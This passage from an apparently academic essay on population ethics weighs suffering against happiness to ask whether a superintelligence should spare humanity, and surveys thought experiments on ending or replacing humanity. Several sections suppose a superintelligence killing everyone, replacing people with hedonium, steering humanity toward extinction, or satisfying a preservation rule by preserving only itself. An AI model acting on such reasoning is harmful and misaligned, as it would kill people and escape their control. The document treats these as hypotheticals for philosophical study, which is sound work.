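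Shulman has argued that the best possible hardware for pain would produce as many units per joule as the best possible hardware for pleasure. If he is right, *d* can't be more than 1. For a classical utilitarian, the loss from even a Milky Way devoted entirely to misery would then be only two galaxies of hedonium. A weighted view would need a *k* of about 20 billion for the loss to exceed the whole.

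Knutsson doubts that the claim has a clear meaning. He compares it to asking whether a joule could produce more units of fear or of pride when nobody has defined a unit of either. He also points out that hardware optimised for pain might be cheaper or easier to create than hardware optimised for pleasure, even if both used energy equally well once running. If so, the same resources could produce more than one unit of suffering for each unit of happiness, and *d* could be above 1.

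Ordinary human lives make *d* much smaller. Häggström's figures, with 10<sup>24</sup> beings in the preserve or 10<sup>45</sup> happier ones in its place, make *g* at most about 10<sup>−21</sup>, not 0.1. If humans produce happiness so inefficiently, they probably produce suffering inefficiently too. With *d* at a tenth of *g*, as before, and a weight of 1,000, the cost is still almost exactly one galaxy of hedonium. For the cost to exceed the whole, *k* would have to reach about 2 × 10<sup>32</sup>. On a weighted view, then, ordinary human misery is not enough to make the cost of a preserve large. The galaxy would have to contain something that suffers far more efficiently than people do, such as vast numbers of digital minds.

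### Giving humanity more than one galaxy

The cost stays small mainly because the preserve is small. The compromise in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* would give humans 0.01% of all resources. The table shows how the cost grows with humanity's share, with *g* at 0.1 and *d* at 0.01 throughout.

| Humanity's share | Cost if *k* = 1 | Cost if *k* = 1,000 | Weight above which the cost exceeds the whole |
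|---|---|---|---|
| 1 galaxy in 20 billion | 1 part in 22 billion | 1 part in 1.8 billion | about 2 trillion |
| 0.01% | 0.009% | 0.11% | about 1 million |
| 10% | 9.1% | 109% | 910 |
| 100% | 91% | 1,090% | 10 |

With a weight of 1,000, the cost exceeds the whole once humanity's share passes about 9%. In general, this happens when *s* is greater than 1/(1 − *g* + *kd*). That is possible only if *kd* is greater than *g*, which means that the view counts human civilisation as net negative. If a view counts it as good on balance, the cost of giving humanity the universe can still be large, but it cannot exceed the whole.

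The formula also covers uncertainty about whether humanity would stay in its galaxy. A 10% chance that people break out and take over everything has the same expected moral loss as a guaranteed 10% share, as long as they would use the resources in the same way. A one in a million chance of a breakout has an expected loss 20,000 times that of the preserve itself. On a weighted view, how securely the machine can confine humanity therefore matters much more than whether the preserve is one galaxy or several.

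### When happiness counts for nothing

A strict negative utilitarian can't use this formula, because it measures everything against the value of hedonium, which is zero on this view. The only good the machine can do is prevent suffering. Let *A* be the suffering it prevents elsewhere, and let *H* be the suffering that results from sparing humanity. The cost of sparing humanity, as a fraction of the good the machine does elsewhere, is *H*/*A*.

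If *A* is 100 and *H* is 1, sparing humanity does 1% as much harm as the machine does good. If *H* is 10,000 instead, sparing humanity does 100 times as much harm as the machine does good. For a given *H*, the ratio of *H* to *A* grows without limit as *A* approaches zero. When *A* is zero, the ratio is undefined, and the machine does no good that could offset even a single headache in the human galaxy.

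The share *s* does not appear in this calculation, so the 20 billion other galaxies matter only if something in them would suffer. If even one of them would otherwise contain as much suffering as the human galaxy, and the machine could prevent it, *A* would be at least as large as *H*. Across 20 billion galaxies, the expected value of *A* is greater than *H* if each has more than a 1 in 20 billion chance of being like that. A strict negative utilitarian who is fairly confident that life is common could therefore regard sparing humanity as a small sacrifice for getting the machine built, if one could not be had without the other. This reasoning would not work for a strict negative utilitarian who thinks that only Earth has sentient life.

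Astronomers' failure to find aliens doesn't show that *A* is zero. Ord noted that people could be alone in the observable universe and still encounter aliens later. A civilisation starting today could reach some of the same places as ours if it is within 33 billion light years, which is twice the radius of the affectable universe. Civilisations that started earlier could reach them from further away. Future contact is ruled out only if no other intelligent life exists within about 79 billion light years.

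### When some suffering outranks everything else

In *How to Model Lexical Priority*, the philosopher Martin Smith explained why representing a lexical threshold view by giving suffering beyond the threshold a value of minus infinity fails. In his example, a doctor can choose between three drugs that cure a fatal disease but have a 20%, 1% and 1 in 100 million chance, respectively, of killing the patient. If the death is infinitely bad, so is any chance of it, and all three drugs come out equally bad, even though the doctor should obviously choose the third.

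The solution is to measure extreme suffering separately from everything else. *A trilemma for the lexical utility model of the precautionary principle* (Stefánsson, 2024) discusses such a rule, which other philosophers had proposed for decisions about health and the environment. Under this rule, the option with the lowest probability of catastrophe is best, and all other costs and benefits only break ties. If several equally bad catastrophes could happen, the best option has the lowest expected number of them.

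Suppose the human galaxy would contain an expected five lives beyond the threshold. If hedonium could never go wrong, these five lives would outrank all the happiness in the other galaxies, and sparing humanity would cost more than the whole. But hedonium might go wrong. A design fault could produce agony instead of pleasure, for example. If this leads to an expected one life of extreme suffering per billion galaxies, the options compare as follows:

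| Plan | Expected lives of extreme suffering |
|---|---|
| Empty universe | 0 |
| Humanity in the Milky Way, nothing elsewhere | 5 |
| Hedonium everywhere | 20 |
| Humanity in the Milky Way, hedonium elsewhere | 25 |

Adding humanity to a universe of hedonium still makes that universe worse. But humanity on its own is better than hedonium on its own, so on these numbers someone with a lexical threshold view should give up the hedonium before giving up humanity. The order could easily be different, because it depends on two risks that nobody knows how to estimate. The count should also include any extreme suffering that the machine prevents elsewhere. If the machine would save 30 alien lives from such suffering, the last plan would prevent more extreme suffering than it caused.

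Stefánsson objected that rules like this give trivial differences enormous importance. He imagined a government considering a lockdown during a pandemic. The health experts agree that without one, the number of extra patients in intensive care will stay at least one below the threshold for a catastrophe. Then the least trustworthy expert arrives late and predicts one patient more than the others' maximum, which would reach the threshold. There is some chance he is right, so no economic benefit can justify staying open. Making the threshold vague doesn't solve the problem, according to Stefánsson, because the government could then choose in circles or find that every option is forbidden. Similarly, a slight doubt about whether the worst pains in the human galaxy would reach the threshold could decide what happens to the whole galaxy.

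Smith would let people ignore some risks based on how abnormal the bad outcome would be rather than how improbable it is. This could favour hedonium over humanity, because extreme suffering would not be abnormal in a galaxy full of people but might be highly abnormal in hedonium that a superintelligence had designed and checked.

### When the value of happiness levels off

Suffering can also outweigh a universe of happiness without any threshold, if additional happiness adds less and less value. *No Easy Eutopia*, an essay by MacAskill and Moorhouse from the research institute Forethought, examines views of this kind, including one on which a tiny amount of misery does great damage. Such views limit how much value humanity's future can add to the universe.

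A simple formula with this shape gives goods that fill *x* star systems a value of *x*/(1 + *x*). One star system is worth 0.5, ten are worth about 0.91, and no number of them reaches 1. If bads follow the same curve below zero, one star system's worth of misery has a value of −0.5.

Now take the civilisation in their example, which covers all 10<sup>22</sup> stars within reach and contains one star system's worth of bads. The same fraction of the world's wealth, about $400 trillion, would be a few millionths of a cent. There are two ways to work out the total:

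- Adding separately: apply the curve to the goods and to the bads, then add the results. The goods are worth almost exactly 1 and the bads −0.5, so the total is 0.5. The civilisation has lost half of all the value it could have achieved.
- Adding jointly: subtract the bads from the goods, then apply the curve to what is left. Nearly 10<sup>22</sup> star systems' worth of goods remain, so the total is still almost exactly 1.

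Under separate addition, the bads weigh so heavily because the goods are already close to their ceiling, where more goods add almost no value, while the first bads count at nearly full strength.

An average galaxy would have 500 billion of the 10<sup>22</sup> stars, so if *d* is 0.01, the human galaxy would contain 5 billion star systems' worth of bads. The loss from sparing humanity then depends on how a view adds up bads and whether there is a limit to how negative their value can be.

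| Method | Total value with humanity spared | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Joint | almost 1 | almost nothing |
| Separate, with a floor of −1 | almost 0 | almost the whole |
| Separate, with a floor of −10 | about −9 | about 10 times the whole |
| Separate, with no floor and −0.5 per star system | about −2.5 billion | about 2.5 billion times the whole |

If the ceiling on the value of goods is 1 and the floor on the value of bads is −1, the loss from keeping humanity can't exceed the value of all the happiness in the universe, because the hedonium elsewhere keeps the value of goods near 1. A deeper floor allows a larger but still limited loss. The loss can grow indefinitely only if there is no floor. In that case, two star systems' worth of misery cancels all the happiness in the universe, and any more misery makes the loss greater than the value of that happiness.

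MacAskill and Moorhouse find any meaningful floor implausible. In a world already close to the floor, further misery hardly counts, so on a view that adds separately, creating a vast amount of it for the sake of a few more goods could be an improvement. They also object to joint addition. If a million galaxies of misery exactly cancel some larger number of happy galaxies, adding one utopia around a single star would turn a future no better than extinction into a nearly ideal one. This leaves separate addition without a floor as perhaps the least implausible bounded view, and it is also the one on which sparing humanity could cause the greatest moral loss.

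Under joint addition, keeping a confined humanity causes little moral loss, but humanity's survival can still be a net loss if there is no limit on how bad a future can be. In one of Forethought's illustrations, the best feasible future is worth 1 and the worst is worth −10,000, so a chance of about 1 in 10,000 of the worst future cancels out a near certainty of the best. Human extinction would not remove this danger if aliens would settle the same region and were even more likely to make it terrible.

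All these results assume that the ceiling applies to the difference humanity makes, not to the value of the universe as a whole. If it applied to the whole universe, the cost formula for finite weights would apply again, because the universe is probably so vast that everything humanity could ever do would barely move it along the curve, and over such a short stretch the curve is almost a straight line. Applying the ceiling only to humanity's contribution avoids this, but strangely, it can make one option better than another even though the other is at least as likely to bring the universe up to any given level of value.

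### A machine that is unsure which view is right

Bostrom's superintelligence might give some probability to several of these views and average their valuations, which requires a common scale. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggested that classical and strict negative utilitarians plausibly agree on how bad suffering is and disagree only about whether happiness counts. If so, a machine that assigns probability *p* to strict negative utilitarianism and the rest to classical utilitarianism counts suffering in full but multiplies the value of happiness by 1 − *p*. This is equivalent to a weighted view with *k* = 1/(1 − *p*).

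A machine that gave classical and strict negative utilitarianism equal probability would act on a weight of 2. One that was 99.9% sure of strict negative utilitarianism would act on a weight of 1,000, at which the loss from the Milky Way would be only 1 part in 1.8 billion. The loss would exceed the whole only if the machine gave classical utilitarianism a probability of less than about 1 in 2 trillion. A lexical threshold view is harder to include in the average because, if extreme suffering keeps its absolute priority, even a tiny probability that the view is true could settle every decision.

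Other ways of setting the scale give different answers. MacAskill and Moorhouse compared two plans. The cautious plan would probably lead to a pleasant but limited utopia, while the bold plan had a 70% chance of a near-ideal future and a 10% chance of a dystopia. They considered three views: one with no bounds on value, one with only a ceiling, and one with both a ceiling and a floor. When they assumed the gap between extinction and the best feasible future was equally important on every view, the bold plan came out far worse than extinction. When they matched the views in pairs, by what each pair seemed to agree on, the bold plan came out far better than the cautious one.

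## Thought experiments about ending or replacing humanity

If a superintelligence has no suffering to prevent elsewhere, a strict negative utilitarian must treat even one headache in the human galaxy as a decisive reason against sparing humanity. Philosophers drew this kind of conclusion long before anyone applied it to machines, and many took it as proof that negative utilitarianism is wrong.

### The ruler with a painless weapon

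In *The world destruction argument*, Knutsson (2019) traced the objection to the Swedish philosopher Ingemar Hedenius, who raised it in 1955 against a view he held himself. Hedenius believed that some evils are too bad for any amount of good to counterbalance. If so, a world that will contain one of those evils seems worse than no world, and ending it before the evil occurs seems right.

The best-known version is R. N. Smart's *Negative Utilitarianism* (1958), which imagines a ruler with a weapon that could destroy the human race instantly and painlessly. Using it would reduce suffering, because everyone now alive would otherwise suffer at least a little before dying naturally. A negative utilitarian must therefore say that the ruler has a duty to use it. Smart thought we would all regard using it as wicked. A utilitarian who counts happiness can explain why, since many of the lives destroyed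 would probably have been happy.

Smart thought the theory was just as unconvincing about single killings. On this theory, a painless death would benefit the victim by sparing him all future toothache and illness. His family might grieve, but they ought to be glad for him. Fear of social disorder would be a reason to regulate killing, perhaps with state licences, but not to forbid it.

Popper, whose remarks on suffering had prompted Smart's paper, also held that we should tolerate the tolerant and resist tyranny. A ruler who kills everyone presumably breaks both rules. Smart replied that tyranny is wrong largely because it leads to misery in the long run, and no one would be left to suffer after the weapon went off. If the rules did conflict with the duty to reduce suffering, he thought a sincere negative utilitarian would have to put that duty first.

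Smart's weapon kills only humans. He suggested that whoever used it would also be the saviour of the animals, but he gave no argument for this. If animals would suffer more once people were gone, a strict negative utilitarian who cares about them might have to oppose using the weapon. Later versions avoid this problem by having the weapon end all sentient life. In that form, the objection shows that strict negative utilitarianism does not count painless killing as wrong in itself.

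### Killing everyone to make room for happier beings

Knutsson accepted that the theory has this implication. He denied that it is a reason to prefer classical utilitarianism, because classical utilitarians must also approve of killing everyone in some situations. He set out five cases, the first two against negative utilitarianism and the other three against classical utilitarianism, which he calls "traditional":

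- Elimination: someone can painlessly kill all humans, or all sentient beings on Earth.
- Paradise with Suffering: the world has become a paradise but would still contain some suffering, possibly mild and brief. Someone can kill everyone in it painlessly.
- Traditional Utilitarian Elimination: the future would contain more suffering than happiness, and someone can prevent it by painlessly killing everyone.
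- Suboptimal Earth: someone can kill everyone and replace them with other beings, such as sentient machines, whose total welfare would be higher, perhaps only slightly.
- Suboptimal Paradise: the world has become a paradise with no suffering at all. Someone can kill everyone in it and create beings with slightly more welfare in total.

The paradise cases come from the philosopher David Pearce. His "pinprick argument", published by BLTC Research, is about ending a world to prevent a single pinprick. The replacement cases are older. In 1984 the philosopher Dale Jamieson described the objection that a utilitarian can't complain if someone painlessly kills everybody and equally happy people take their place. Knutsson observed that academics have barely mentioned this argument since, although they keep citing Smart's.

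Suboptimal Earth also closely resembles Bostrom's worry that a superintelligence might turn people into hedonium, killing everyone and replacing them with something happier. Anyone who wants a preservation requirement to stop a classical utilitarian machine from doing this already accepts much of Knutsson's point.

In some situations, classical utilitarians must favour killing everyone and negative utilitarians must oppose it. Suppose humanity's future would contain 50 units of happiness and 10 of suffering. Someone could instead kill everyone and create beings whose future would contain 500 units of happiness and 400 of suffering. A classical utilitarian has to prefer the replacement because happiness minus suffering would rise from 40 to 100, while a strict negative utilitarian has to reject it because suffering would rise from 10 to 400.

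Knutsson finds the classical utilitarian's killings harder to accept. Killing to prevent something worse is among the least objectionable kinds of killing, as when a vet puts down an injured animal or a police officer kills someone who is about to murder others. Creating happier beings doesn't seem to justify killing anyone. But the comparison makes Smart's ruler look better than he is, because most of his victims are neither in agony nor about to murder anyone, and they want to live.

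The parallel is also weaker if nobody replaces the dead. Suppose someone could painlessly end all sentient life for good, with no other effects. A strict negative utilitarian must approve if the future would contain any suffering. A classical utilitarian must approve only if it would contain more suffering than happiness, and will therefore oppose many killings that the negative utilitarian must support. Knutsson objected to the claim that classical utilitarianism favours killing everyone in fewer situations, because nobody has explained how to count situations. The comparison here doesn't require counting, because every future with more suffering than happiness contains some suffering. But this defence does not help a classical utilitarian who could replace humanity.

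One can also resist the parallel by comparing what remains afterwards, since Suboptimal Earth ends with a world full of happy beings and Elimination ends with nobody. Torbjörn Tännsjö, a classical utilitarian who appears to endorse Smart's objection, has written fondly of a future in which humans give way to happier successors and every twinkling star is "a blissful robot", though he did not propose killing anyone to bring it about. Someone who shares his hopes may think the worst thing about Smart's case is that nobody is left, and so mind replacement less. Someone who mainly objects to the killing will find the two theories about equally bad.

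Classical and negative utilitarianism both imply that killing is right whenever it leads to the best outcome. Knutsson expects his argument to work equally well against theories that give priority to the worse off, and even against some that also value beauty and courage. It does not work against a theory that forbids killing innocent people whatever the benefit, because such a theory does not permit the killing in any of the five cases. So his reply succeeds against classical utilitarians who use Smart's case to argue for their own theory, but it gives nobody else a reason to become a negative utilitarian.

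Utilitarians could also say that people misjudge these cases because nobody can imagine so many beings or such extreme happiness. Knutsson (2017) pointed out, in an appendix he cut before publication, that a negative utilitarian can say the same about extreme suffering. One can also rewrite the cases with fewer beings and ordinary levels of welfare, and killing everyone would still be the best act according to each theory.

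A more practical defence is that people usually get better results by following ordinary moral rules than by calculating consequences, so a good utilitarian would develop a character that rules out killing everyone. Knutsson thinks this helps neither theory. The defence is about which habits to develop, so killing everyone could still be the right act. When the stakes are this high, a utilitarian might also be right to set the rules aside and calculate. The defence is even weaker for a superintelligence, because the rules are mainly useful to agents who calculate badly or in their own favour.

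Attitudes to risk can also lead to a preference for extinction. In *Effective altruism, risk, and human extinction*, Pettigrew (2022) started from the observation that efforts to secure a long happy future also raise the chance of a long miserable one, though by less. Suppose survival gives humanity a 70% chance of a future worth 100 and a 30% chance of one worth −100, while extinction is worth 0. The expected value of survival is 40. But a risk-averse person might weight the bad future as if its probability were 60%, which lowers the value of survival to −20, below that of extinction. This person weighs happiness and suffering equally and is only being cautious about bad outcomes. Pettigrew expected most readers to find the conclusion troubling and also examined ways to resist it.

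### Adding a need for autonomy

In *Exit Duty Generator*, Häyry (2023) tried to keep negative utilitarianism without the duty to destroy the world. Happiness still counts for nothing in his version, but people have two basic needs, to avoid suffering and to run their own lives, and frustrating one is as bad as frustrating the other.

To derive duties, he asks whether something frustrates a basic need, whether those affected accept this, and whether they could avoid it by themselves. If they don't accept it and can't avoid it, others have a provisional duty to help. But if helping would frustrate somebody else's basic needs, the theory doesn't determine what to do, and people have to decide using other ethical arguments.

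Häyry applied this to a button that would make humanity vanish instantly. Continuing to exist means more suffering, but humanity can accept it, and if it does, nobody has a duty to press the button. He thought humanity would be wise to choose extinction, and entitled to go ahead if everyone freely agreed, but even then it would have no moral duty to do so. He extended some protection to animals too. They can't make plans about their survival, but they avoid death, and he thought it safest to treat this as a kind of will to live.

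The second need does not protect humanity by itself. Häyry wrote that the longer people stay around, the more pain and thwarted autonomy there will be. If the aim were simply to minimise both, pressing the button would be justified, because it would frustrate everyone's autonomy once but prevent countless later frustrations. Häyry rules out the killing because he holds that nobody may trade some people's basic needs against those of others without further argument. He acknowledged that this constraint comes from outside standard utilitarianism. A classical utilitarian could also adopt it, and would then no longer have to approve of Suboptimal Earth.

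It is also doubtful that humanity can accept suffering on behalf of everyone who will suffer. Future people haven't agreed to anything, and some of them will have terrible lives. Häyry denies that parents' wishes are enough to justify bringing someone into a life of pain and frustration, and concludes that people have a strong provisional duty not to reproduce. But humanity can continue only if people reproduce, so it is hard to see why its continued suffering should count as voluntary.

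### Machines that conclude nobody should exist

In Smart's case, a ruler acting on a disputed theory might conclude that everyone should be killed. Häggström and the philosopher Thomas Metzinger imagined superintelligences, presumably wiser than such a ruler, that reach the same conclusion.

Häggström describes a classical utilitarian machine that exterminates all sentient beings because every one of them suffers more than it enjoys. The case is Traditional Utilitarian Elimination with a machine in charge, and it shows that giving happiness full weight does not guarantee humanity's safety. The machine could not produce hedonium to offset the net suffering in a human preserve, so unless it was also ending suffering elsewhere, sparing humanity would do more harm than all the good the machine did. Preserving humanity would then be a net moral loss, even though the machine gives suffering no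 special weight.

The case needs an extreme discovery only because Häggström applied it to every possible sentient being. J. J. C. Smart, a classical utilitarian, wrote that someone with his view could want to blow up the world only if they thought, like Schopenhauer, that most sentient beings are more miserable than happy. Knutsson pointed out that much less would be enough, because a classical utilitarian would have to favour ending the world even if everyone alive today were happy, as long as the future as a whole would be bad and nobody could improve it.

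The superintelligence in Metzinger (2017), in *Benevolent Artificial Anti-Natalism (BAAN)*, is not out of control. It respects the values that people gave it, and people accept that it understands ethics better than they do. Anti-natalism is the view that coming into existence is bad and that people should not have children. The machine arrives at it from four premises:

- Suffering predominates. Sentient beings on Earth suffer far more often than they realise, and biological creatures almost never achieve even a neutral balance over their lives.
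- An "existence bias" hides this from them. Evolution made us do almost anything to stay alive, whether or not it is in our interest.
- Suffering has priority. It is not simply the opposite of happiness, because it comes with an urgent need for change and a feeling of losing control. Most people already think it more urgent to help someone who is suffering than to make a contented person happier.
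- Nobody can suffer from not existing.

The machine concludes that not existing is in the best interest of all future self-conscious beings on Earth and "decides to act benevolently". Metzinger did not specify what it does next. He noted that anti-natalists generally don't call for killing, and imagined the machine gently trying to persuade people to let humanity end peacefully.

The conclusion seems to depend mostly on the first premise, since even a classical utilitarian would find a world of mostly negative lives bad. But a classical utilitarian machine could respond by creating beings that are happier than any biological creature. To rule out that response, the third premise must claim more than Metzinger's argument for it supports. Someone can agree that suffering is more urgent and still hold a weighted view, on which enough new happiness would be worth creating. Metzinger left open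 whether the machine would give suffering absolute or only relative priority.

The existence bias supports the argument less than it appears to. If people would want to go on living however bad their lives were, that wish is poor evidence that their lives are good. But the bias is not evidence that their lives are bad, since a person with a wonderful life would have it too.

Metzinger said that the scenario "is not a prediction" and did not assign it a probability. He wanted to show that anti-natalism could conceivably come from moral insight instead of a programming error. He also accepted that the first premise might be false, or that people might make it false by using technology to alter their own minds. The machine only works out how to make our existing moral intuitions consistent, and Metzinger did not assume that there are moral facts for it to discover.

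Gloor, in *A reply to Thomas Metzinger's BAAN thought experiment*, objected that the set-up is underdetermined. There is no single correct way to teach a machine ethics, so its designers first have to decide what they mean by "ethics", and their decisions may settle the result. If the machine learns people's values from their choices, it will record a strong preference for living, because almost everyone chooses to stay alive, and it will never diagnose a bias. If it works out what people would want if they were better informed and more consistent, it might reach Metzinger's conclusion, but people's values conflict, and there are many ways to resolve the conflicts. Even if the designers train it on examples, somebody has to choose and label them.

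The machine could therefore become an anti-natalist only if its designers had allowed it to reach a conclusion that most people would reject. Gloor sympathises with the idea of an existence bias, though he thinks Metzinger neglected people's goals and the meaning they find in life. For Gloor, the real question is whether we would let a machine overrule our wish to exist or forbid it from ever questioning that wish. A requirement to preserve humanity forbids such questioning, so it protects humanity whether or not the machine is right.

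The objection is strongest if there are no moral facts, as Metzinger believes. If there were, a machine aiming at moral rightness would have something to discover that did not depend on its designers' tastes, though the designers would still have to explain which facts it should look for. Gloor prefers a compromise that people with many different values could support, which probably rules out universal anti-natalism.

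### Letting an asteroid hit

An objection to killing everyone may have little to do with whether humanity's survival is good. In *Would extinction be so bad?*, Crisp (2021) separated the two questions with a case that involves no killer. An asteroid is about to strike Earth and permanently end all life on it, and Crisp asks whether you should deflect it if only you could.

Roger Crisp, a moral philosopher at Oxford, thought it was not obvious that extinction by an asteroid would be bad. He used a test from the philosopher C. I. Lewis, which is to judge an outcome by imagining that you live through all the experiences in it. Crisp said that if God offered him every pleasure and pain that will occur if the asteroid misses, he would refuse. He then considered a smaller choice, between not existing and an hour of severe torture followed by any amount of pleasure and other goods. He found it reasonable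 to think that nothing could make up for the torture, in which case the best outcome would be for the asteroid to hit. But he insisted that he was not claiming that extinction would be good, only that it might be, and that the question deserves far more attention.

People who have never been tortured may be poor judges of this choice. The journalist Jacobo Timerman, whom Crisp quoted, was tortured in Argentina and concluded that he could not convey the pain. Even people who have felt severe pain may judge it poorly later. The writer Harriet Martineau, who had a painful tumour, found that once the pain stopped she couldn't remember what it had been like. This weakens confident rejections of Crisp's view, and also weakens his own judgement, because he too was imagining the torture, and happiness far beyond anything people have felt may be just as hard to imagine.

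In a longer paper, *Pessimism about the Future*, Crisp considered what happens if the torture is divided up. It may be reasonable to refuse a long happy life because it starts with an hour of agony. But refusing looks like a mistake if the same 3,600 seconds are scattered across a vast and otherwise happy life, each as a brief, terrible twinge. Crisp replied that we may be underestimating what the scattered seconds add up to. He also suggested that torture includes dread and despair, which take time to develop, so each separate second may be less bad than a second of continuous torture.

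Crisp also suspected that people favour deflecting the asteroid because they favour whatever already exists. To test this, he imagined that you could prevent the existence of a new world with billions of excruciating lives and billions of excellent ones. He thought that if you are reluctant to let that world begin, you should be more willing to let the asteroid hit ours. The test is useful, but the two choices differ in more than whether the world already exists. Nobody dies if the new world never begins, whereas the asteroid kills billions of people who have plans, families and a claim to your help.

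Letting people die is easier to defend than killing them. Crisp quoted the philosopher Bernard Williams, who wrote that if we really grasped the world's suffering and acted on it, "surely we would annihilate the planet". Crisp noted that Williams meant actively destroying the planet, while his own case involves only failing to deflect an asteroid. Although his argument would not justify sending an asteroid, he held that even someone who believes in strict moral duties could reasonably let one hit, because deflecting it would benefit some people but lead to the torture of innocent people later.

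### Going extinct and being extinct

In *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*, Torres (2025) distinguished Going Extinct, the process of humanity dying out, from Being Extinct, the lasting absence of people afterwards. Almost everyone agrees that Going Extinct would be bad if it involved suffering or early deaths, but they disagree about what Being Extinct would add morally.

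On equivalence views, it adds nothing, so human extinction is exactly as bad as the way it happens. On further-loss views, it is a separate loss, perhaps of future happiness or of art and science. Pro-extinctionists think that being extinct would be better than continuing to exist. The differences show up clearly if a superintelligence could end humanity in either of two ways:

| Position | The machine persuades everyone to stop having children | The machine kills everyone |
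|---|---|---|
| Equivalence | Not bad, if people choose freely and nobody suffers | Very bad, because of the suffering and early deaths |
| Further loss | Very bad, because future generations would never exist | Worse still, because people also die early |
| Pro-extinction | Better than humanity continuing | The killing is very bad, but the empty world is better than a populated one |

Torres, who mostly favours an equivalence view, added that the process of going extinct could be worse than the number of deaths suggests. People who live through an ordinary disaster can take comfort in knowing that the world will go on, but people who knew that everyone was about to die would lose that comfort and, with it, perhaps much of what gave their lives meaning.

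An outcome can be "better" here without being good. According to Torres, Knutsson thinks that an empty world would be the best possible world but not a good one. The word "human" can also mislead. Bostrom has defined humanity as intelligent life that originates on Earth, which would include a superintelligence built here. On that definition, Suboptimal Earth need not involve human extinction, even though everyone dies. If a rule requiring the preservation of humanity used the same definition, a machine could kill every person and still comply by preserving itself.

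Benatar, a pro-extinctionist, distinguished a "killing-extinction" from a "dying-extinction", in which people stop having children and the last generation lives out its life. In *Better Never to Have Been*, he argued that it would be better if humanity became extinct through dying-extinction, the only route he accepts. He was willing to consider creating a few more people, against his own principle, if this would spare the final generation a miserable end.

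The philosopher Ema Sullivan-Bissett argued in *Better to return whence we came* that Benatar describes human life as a fate worse than death, which implies that it is better to cease to exist. Benatar's defence depends on his view that death seriously harms the person who dies. But even if ceasing to exist were better for people, it would not follow that anyone may kill them, because people can have a right to decide about their own lives even when others believe they are deciding badly.

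Judging humanity's continuation a loss therefore does not entail that killing is right. That conclusion also requires the premises that people must always bring about the best outcome they can and that killing would do so. Benatar and Häyry reject the first premise. A strict negative utilitarian who accepts it can still reject the second, because an attempt to end humanity might cause more suffering than it prevented. A superintelligence with the moral rightness target would need much less to move from the judgement to killing, because it is instructed to do what is morally best. If a maximising theory were true, whether it killed would depend only on whether killing would bring about the best outcome.

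### What an invented case can test

Smart's case is a fair test, even though it is far-fetched. A theory meant to determine which acts are right in every situation must cover painless weapons too. If its implications there are unacceptable, the theory is wrong as it stands, even if nobody will ever own such a weapon.

In *Pessimism about the Future*, Crisp denies that a counter-intuitive implication by itself counts against a principle. He asks for reasons for the opposing judgement, and warns that human beings may be prejudiced in favour of their own existence. Benatar likewise considers common intuitions about procreation and extinction unreliable. But both also rely on intuitions, Crisp about an hour of torture and Benatar about the absence of pain. If judgements about extreme cases are worthless, Smart's objection to suffering-focused views fails, but those views also lose much of their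 support.

These cases give no evidence about how much suffering there is, because the facts in them are stipulated. Smart stipulated that the weapon was certain to reduce suffering. Metzinger stipulated that his machine "knows" that biological creatures almost never achieve a positive balance, so its superior intelligence is no evidence for that claim.

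## Surveys of how people weigh suffering, happiness and extinction

Philosophers who argue about tortured lives and painless weapons mostly rely on their own intuitions. Psychologists have asked much larger groups how much happiness makes up for suffering and how bad human extinction would be. The answers help show whether ordinary opinion is closer to a weighted view or to a lexical threshold view, though they can't establish which moral view is correct. The two views have very different implications for how bad it would be to spare humanity.

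### How many happy people make up for one who suffers?

*Population ethical intuitions* (Caviola, Althaus and colleagues, 2022) reports nine online experiments with 5,776 participants in the United States. One experiment divided 474 people into two groups. The first group imagined a world of 1,000 people, some of whom constantly felt something like falling in love, while the rest constantly felt something like being tortured. Participants said what percentage would have to be happy for it to be better for this world to exist than not to. The average answer was 76%, or about three happy people for each unhappy one.

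The second group imagined that everyone in the world alternated between the two states, and wanted people to be happy 75% of the time, nearly the same answer. Popper objected to weighing one person's pain against another's pleasure. If participants had shared his objection, they should have asked for much more happiness when some people suffered and others were happy.

The three-to-one ratio could arise simply because torture is more intense than falling in love. To test this, the researchers gave 278 people a version with mild feelings of equal intensity, so that anyone in the imagined population who had an hour of each would call the two hours together neutral. Participants still wanted about 61% happiness, a ratio of roughly 1.5 to one. But the most common answer was 51%, and 37% of participants answered 50% or 51%, much as a classical utilitarian would.

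An experiment with 356 people suggests that it is a mistake to treat these ratios as moral weights. Its scale ran from −100, the worst suffering imaginable, to +100, the greatest bliss, with −1 and +1 for very mild feelings. The last column of the table shows what a classical utilitarian would answer if "mild" means 1 and "extreme" means 100.

| Happy people | Unhappy people | Average share required to be happy | Classical utilitarian's answer |
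|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely happy | Extremely unhappy | 72% | just over 50% |
| Mildly happy | Mildly unhappy | 65% | just over 50% |
| Mildly happy | Extremely unhappy | 82% | just over 99% |
| Extremely happy | Mildly unhappy | 62% | about 1% |

When the happiness was mild and the suffering extreme, the average answer implies that suffering has only about a twentieth of the weight of happiness. When the happiness was extreme and the suffering mild, it implies that suffering has about 160 times the weight of happiness. Probably nobody's moral view includes both weights. Participants seem to have felt that a good world needs a comfortable majority of happy people, and to have adjusted the size of that majority only slightly for how intense the feelings were.

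So the ratios may not be reliable for use in further calculations. *Is There a Predominance of Suffering?* applies the asymmetry to the life evaluations in the World Happiness Report and gets a negative total, but that result depends on the assumption that the asymmetry measures a weight.

Bruers (2025), in *Evaluation 1 of "Population ethical intuitions"*, praised the statistics but warned that framing effects are hard to avoid in such surveys. In comments highlighted in the Unjournal's evaluation of the study, he thought the researchers had concluded too quickly that people weigh suffering more, and suggested reversing the question, for instance by asking how many unhappy people it would take to make a world bad overall. If people again wanted a large majority, the original answers would reflect caution about judging mixed worlds rather than extra concern about suffering.

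### Finite ratios and flat refusals

The average answers don't look lexical, whatever the exact weight. Someone who thinks no amount of happiness makes up for torture should have required 100% of the inhabitants to be happy, but the average participant accepted a world in which about 240 of every 1,000 people live in something like constant torture.

An average can hide much stronger views among some participants. If half had answered 51% and half 99%, the average would be 75%, although half would want 99 happy people for each unhappy one. But refusals cannot have been the norm, because with an average of 76% and a standard deviation of 17 points, at most a third of the participants can have answered 100%.

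People demand far more happiness when they have to cause the suffering themselves. In a pilot for the same project, 172 people considered pushing a button to create a world with 10 people who generally suffer and some number who are generally happy. The median participant wanted 1,000 happy people, or 100 for each person who suffers.

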